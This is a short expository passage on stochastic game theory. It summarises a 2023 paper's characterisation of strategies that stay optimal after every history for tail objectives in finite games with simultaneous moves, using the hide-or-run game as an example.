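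The 2023 paper also characterises the strategies that are optimal after every history, for tail conditions in finite games with simultaneous moves. Such a strategy must always play an optimal mixed action of the one-stage game. It must also win with probability 1 if play settles among states that share the same positive value, even if that value is only 1/2. Otherwise, after some histories, its chance of winning would be close to 0 and so below the value. These two conditions are also sufficient. The first ensures that play settles among states of equal value, and that the expected value there is at least the value at the start.

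A strategy of this kind exists exactly when some strategy always plays optimally in the one-stage games and has a positive guarantee from every state of positive value. In hide-or-run, only hiding forever meets the first requirement, and its guarantee is 0. When both requirements hold, one can treat each group of states with equal positive value as a separate game in which the maximiser may use only his optimal mixed actions and leaving the group counts as a win. No move within the group can lower the value, so restarting a good strategy works again, despite the simultaneous moves. If the goal is to visit certain states infinitely often, or only finitely often, the resulting strategy can be stationary.
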